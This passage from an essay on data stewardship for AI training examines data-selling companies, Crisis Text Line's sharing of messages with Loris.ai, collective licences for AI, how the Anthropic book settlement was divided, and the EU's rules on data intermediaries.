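People can also join a company that sells their data for them. platform.coop's *Data Intermediaries*, an undated post written soon after ChatGPT became popular, reports that private companies of this kind greatly outnumber cooperatives and have far more members. Gener8 had about 600,000 members and Swash about 320,000, and both collect browsing data. Venture capital helped such companies spend heavily on recruiting members. But investors get their money back only when somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange, so members' data becomes part of what the founders are selling.

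The post comes from a group that promotes cooperatives, and it does not show that members of the companies were worse off. A member who earns $20 a year from a company does better than one who owns an equal share of a cooperative that no buyer has heard of. A steward needs many members before it has anything to sell, and small cooperatives rarely have the money to recruit them.

### A charity that shared its messages

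A steward can be disloyal even if it has no investors. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers text with people in distress, some of them suicidal. In 2018 it launched a for-profit company, Loris.ai, to make software that helps customer service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity owned part of Loris and gave it data from the messages after removing names and other identifying details.

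Politico reported in January 2022 that Crisis Text Line was sharing data with Loris. The charity argued that users had agreed to its terms of service and that the company could help pay for the helpline. After an outcry, it stopped sharing data within days and asked Loris to delete what it had.

The charity needed money, and its managers may well have believed that the arrangement would help people in crisis. But someone thinking about suicide is unlikely to read the terms of service carefully, and the people who sent the messages had no vote on what happened to those messages. American law stops a charity from paying out profits to owners, but not from using its users' data to raise money.

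### Collective licences for AI

Collecting societies already have members, contracts and a way of paying people, so they can start licensing to AI developers faster than a new steward could. In 2024 Germany's GEMA proposed a licence that would charge companies 30 percent of their net income from AI that generates music. In September 2025 Sweden's STIM launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for fees and a share of revenue. That year, British societies representing authors and publishers announced plans for a text licence for people who could not negotiate with a developer themselves.

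Dividing the money will be harder than it is for radio. A station can list the songs it played, but a model does not produce a list of the training songs it relied on for a particular tune. STIM requires its licensees to use software that estimates which ones they were. If the estimates are poor, a society might instead divide the money according to each writer's share of radio royalties. The biggest earners would then collect most of the AI money too, even if a model had learned more from an obscure folk musician than from a hit that resembled a thousand others.

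The necessary records are often missing as well. Jia and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,800 data sets, over 70 percent of which lacked licence information. Vincent and colleagues therefore want more research on measuring how much particular data contributes to a model. Better measurements might not solve the problem of the one-cent member, because paying people exactly what their data adds at the margin would give almost everyone almost nothing. A society that wants to share the whole gain has to choose a rule for dividing it, and its members will disagree about the rule.

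New collectives have appeared for websites too. The RSL Collective, a non-profit that started in 2025 and borrowed ideas from ASCAP, offers to negotiate with AI companies for any site that joins. Reddit was among its early supporters. A collective like this could get websites a fair price from AI companies without getting anything for the people who wrote the posts, since its members are the sites.

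### How the Anthropic book settlement was divided

The largest payment so far from an AI developer to creators came from a lawsuit. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books without permission if it had obtained them legally, but he did not accept that training excused downloading pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the authors and publishers of books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

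In a class action, a few lawyers represent a large group of people who mostly never chose them. They have an obvious opportunity to take too much, so the court has to approve their fee. Here the lawyers first planned to ask for 20 percent of the money, then asked for 12.5 percent, and the judge gave them 6.8 percent. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) includes a calculation of what was left:

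| Where the money goes | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and publishers | $1,377.5 million | 91.8% |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million | 6.8% |
| Lawyers' expenses and administration | $20.9 million | 1.4% |
| Extra payments to three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 | less than 0.01% |

Each claimed book should therefore earn about $3,127. A 20 percent fee would have reduced that to about $2,677, so the cuts added roughly $450 a book. Two groups of lawyers who had worked with class counsel appealed in August because they wanted a share of the fees.

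Authors and publishers then divide the payment for each book. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026), the default for most ordinary and university press books is an equal split, provided the publisher still holds the rights. Self-published authors and those who have regained their rights receive the full payment. Textbooks have no default split, and a court-appointed official settles unresolved disputes. The administrator expected to send the first payments, of $2,203.56 per book, in the week of 23 November. The rest should follow once Anthropic has made its final payment, which its recent stock market listing brought forward.

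Many authors resent the equal split. Bloomsbury expected about 14,000 of its titles to qualify, which would bring the company roughly $21 million. But the default follows publishing contracts, which commonly divide money from copyright lawsuits equally. Authors whose contracts say something else can claim a different share. More than 170 publishers supplied contact details that helped the administrator find authors.

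Publishers' mistakes cost some authors their entire payment. The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and registration was often the publisher's job. Macmillan has offered to compensate authors whose books it failed to register, and the Authors Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

Claimants filed for 91.3 percent of eligible books, compared with about 10 percent in a typical class action. The money for unclaimed books goes to the claimants, which adds about $270 to each payment. Like leftover royalties at a collecting society, this money goes to people who are easy to find, but it is split equally among the claimed books, so the owners of bestsellers do not get a larger share.

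The settlement paid for piracy and did not set a price for training. Alsup's ruling on training applies only to the three authors who brought the case, but if other American courts follow it, a developer could buy one copy of each book and owe the authors nothing more. Authors would then have little to withhold, even if their representatives behaved well. The settlement also shows that a powerful outsider can do a lot to limit a representative's share, but no proposal for data stewards has a judge routinely review what the steward keeps.

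### Fiduciary duty, votes and the right to leave

A fiduciary duty to users would have made the Crisis Text Line arrangement much harder to defend, because a charity with that duty could not easily give users' messages to a company it partly owned. But a member who loses 98 cents will not hire a lawyer to enforce the duty, so enforcement would depend on class actions or a regulator with the power to inspect the steward's accounts.

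The duty also covers only members. Henderson and Prewitt give the example of someone who sends a DNA sample to the genetic testing company 23andMe. The sample also reveals information about the person's relatives, who may not want anyone to have it. A steward that loyally got a high price for its members' genetic data might harm people who never joined. Henderson and Prewitt would make coalitions accountable to one another through a common regulator, but no country has set up such a system.

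Members' votes work better if each member has one vote, as in most cooperatives, because the largest earners then cannot outvote everyone else. But members still need to take part, and at Spain's SGAE, fewer than one in ten eligible members voted on the 2019 reforms. Members with a few dollars a year at stake would probably care less. Choosing a small panel of members at random and paying them to study the accounts might work better than asking 600,000 people to vote.

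The right to leave is the safeguard that Delacroix and Lawrence's trusts rely on most, because people are supposed to move to another trust if they dislike their own. In the example of the 100 members, leaving does very little damage to the steward:

| Members who leave | Value of the remaining data | Loss to the steward's pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.00 | $0.01 |
| 15 | $98.84 | $0.17 |
| 50 | $98.04 | $0.97 |
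| 90 | $90.91 | $8.10 |
| 99 | $50.00 | $49.01 |

If half the members of a data pool left, the developer using it would hardly notice. Something similar may have happened when 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. About 15 percent of its customers asked it to delete their data, yet the winning bid for the company rose from $256 million to $305 million. The company had other assets, and the bidders may have had their own reasons, so the case is only suggestive.

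Data also differs from songs in that a member who leaves cannot take it all back, because a developer that has trained a model on the data will usually keep the model. Leaving is a stronger threat when each person's contribution is distinctive, as with a famous songwriter's catalogue or the records of patients with a rare disease. It would also be stronger if members could move together, as journal editors sometimes do.

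### The EU's neutrality rules

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, is the main law written for organisations like these. A company that connects people who have data with those who want to use it must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and it cannot use the data for its own purposes. Henderson and Prewitt complain that the Act treats such companies as "marketplaces, not fiduciaries". This is slightly unfair, because a service that helps individuals exercise their data rights must act in their best interest. But the Act gives members no vote and does not limit the share of the money a company can keep.

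The Act also doesn't cover some of the cases that matter most for AI. It excludes services that collect data, add substantial value and license the result without putting the two sides in contact. A steward that bought data and resold it this way could keep 99 percent without having to follow the neutrality rules. The Act also excludes services that focus on copyrighted work, so collecting societies fall under the EU's separate directive instead.

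Only 27 companies have registered, though officials had expected 100 to 150, according to *Data Intermediation Services*, a guide by the software company SealMetrics. The European Commission (2025) has proposed moving the rules into another law, the Data Act, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Registration would become voluntary, but only registered companies could use the official label, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. SealMetrics adds that companies would no longer need a separate legal entity.

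Lighter rules might attract more stewards, and a law that covers 27 companies protects few people. But EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from a network of digital rights groups, warns that the label could come to mean very little. A steward that planned to use its members' data for its own products could choose not to register. Members would have to notice the missing label, and experience with kosher food suggests this works only if some of them care a great deal.

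The existing rules remain in force for now. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), national governments agreed their position on the Omnibus on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The final Omnibus may differ from the Commission's version, since a draft by two of the Parliament's committees in June included new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

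Another part of the package could matter more to stewards than the label. The governments' text would let developers use personal data to build AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this argument, but lawyers dispute whether it is valid. If the text becomes law, a steward could follow every neutrality rule and still have little to bargain with except data that developers cannot collect without it.
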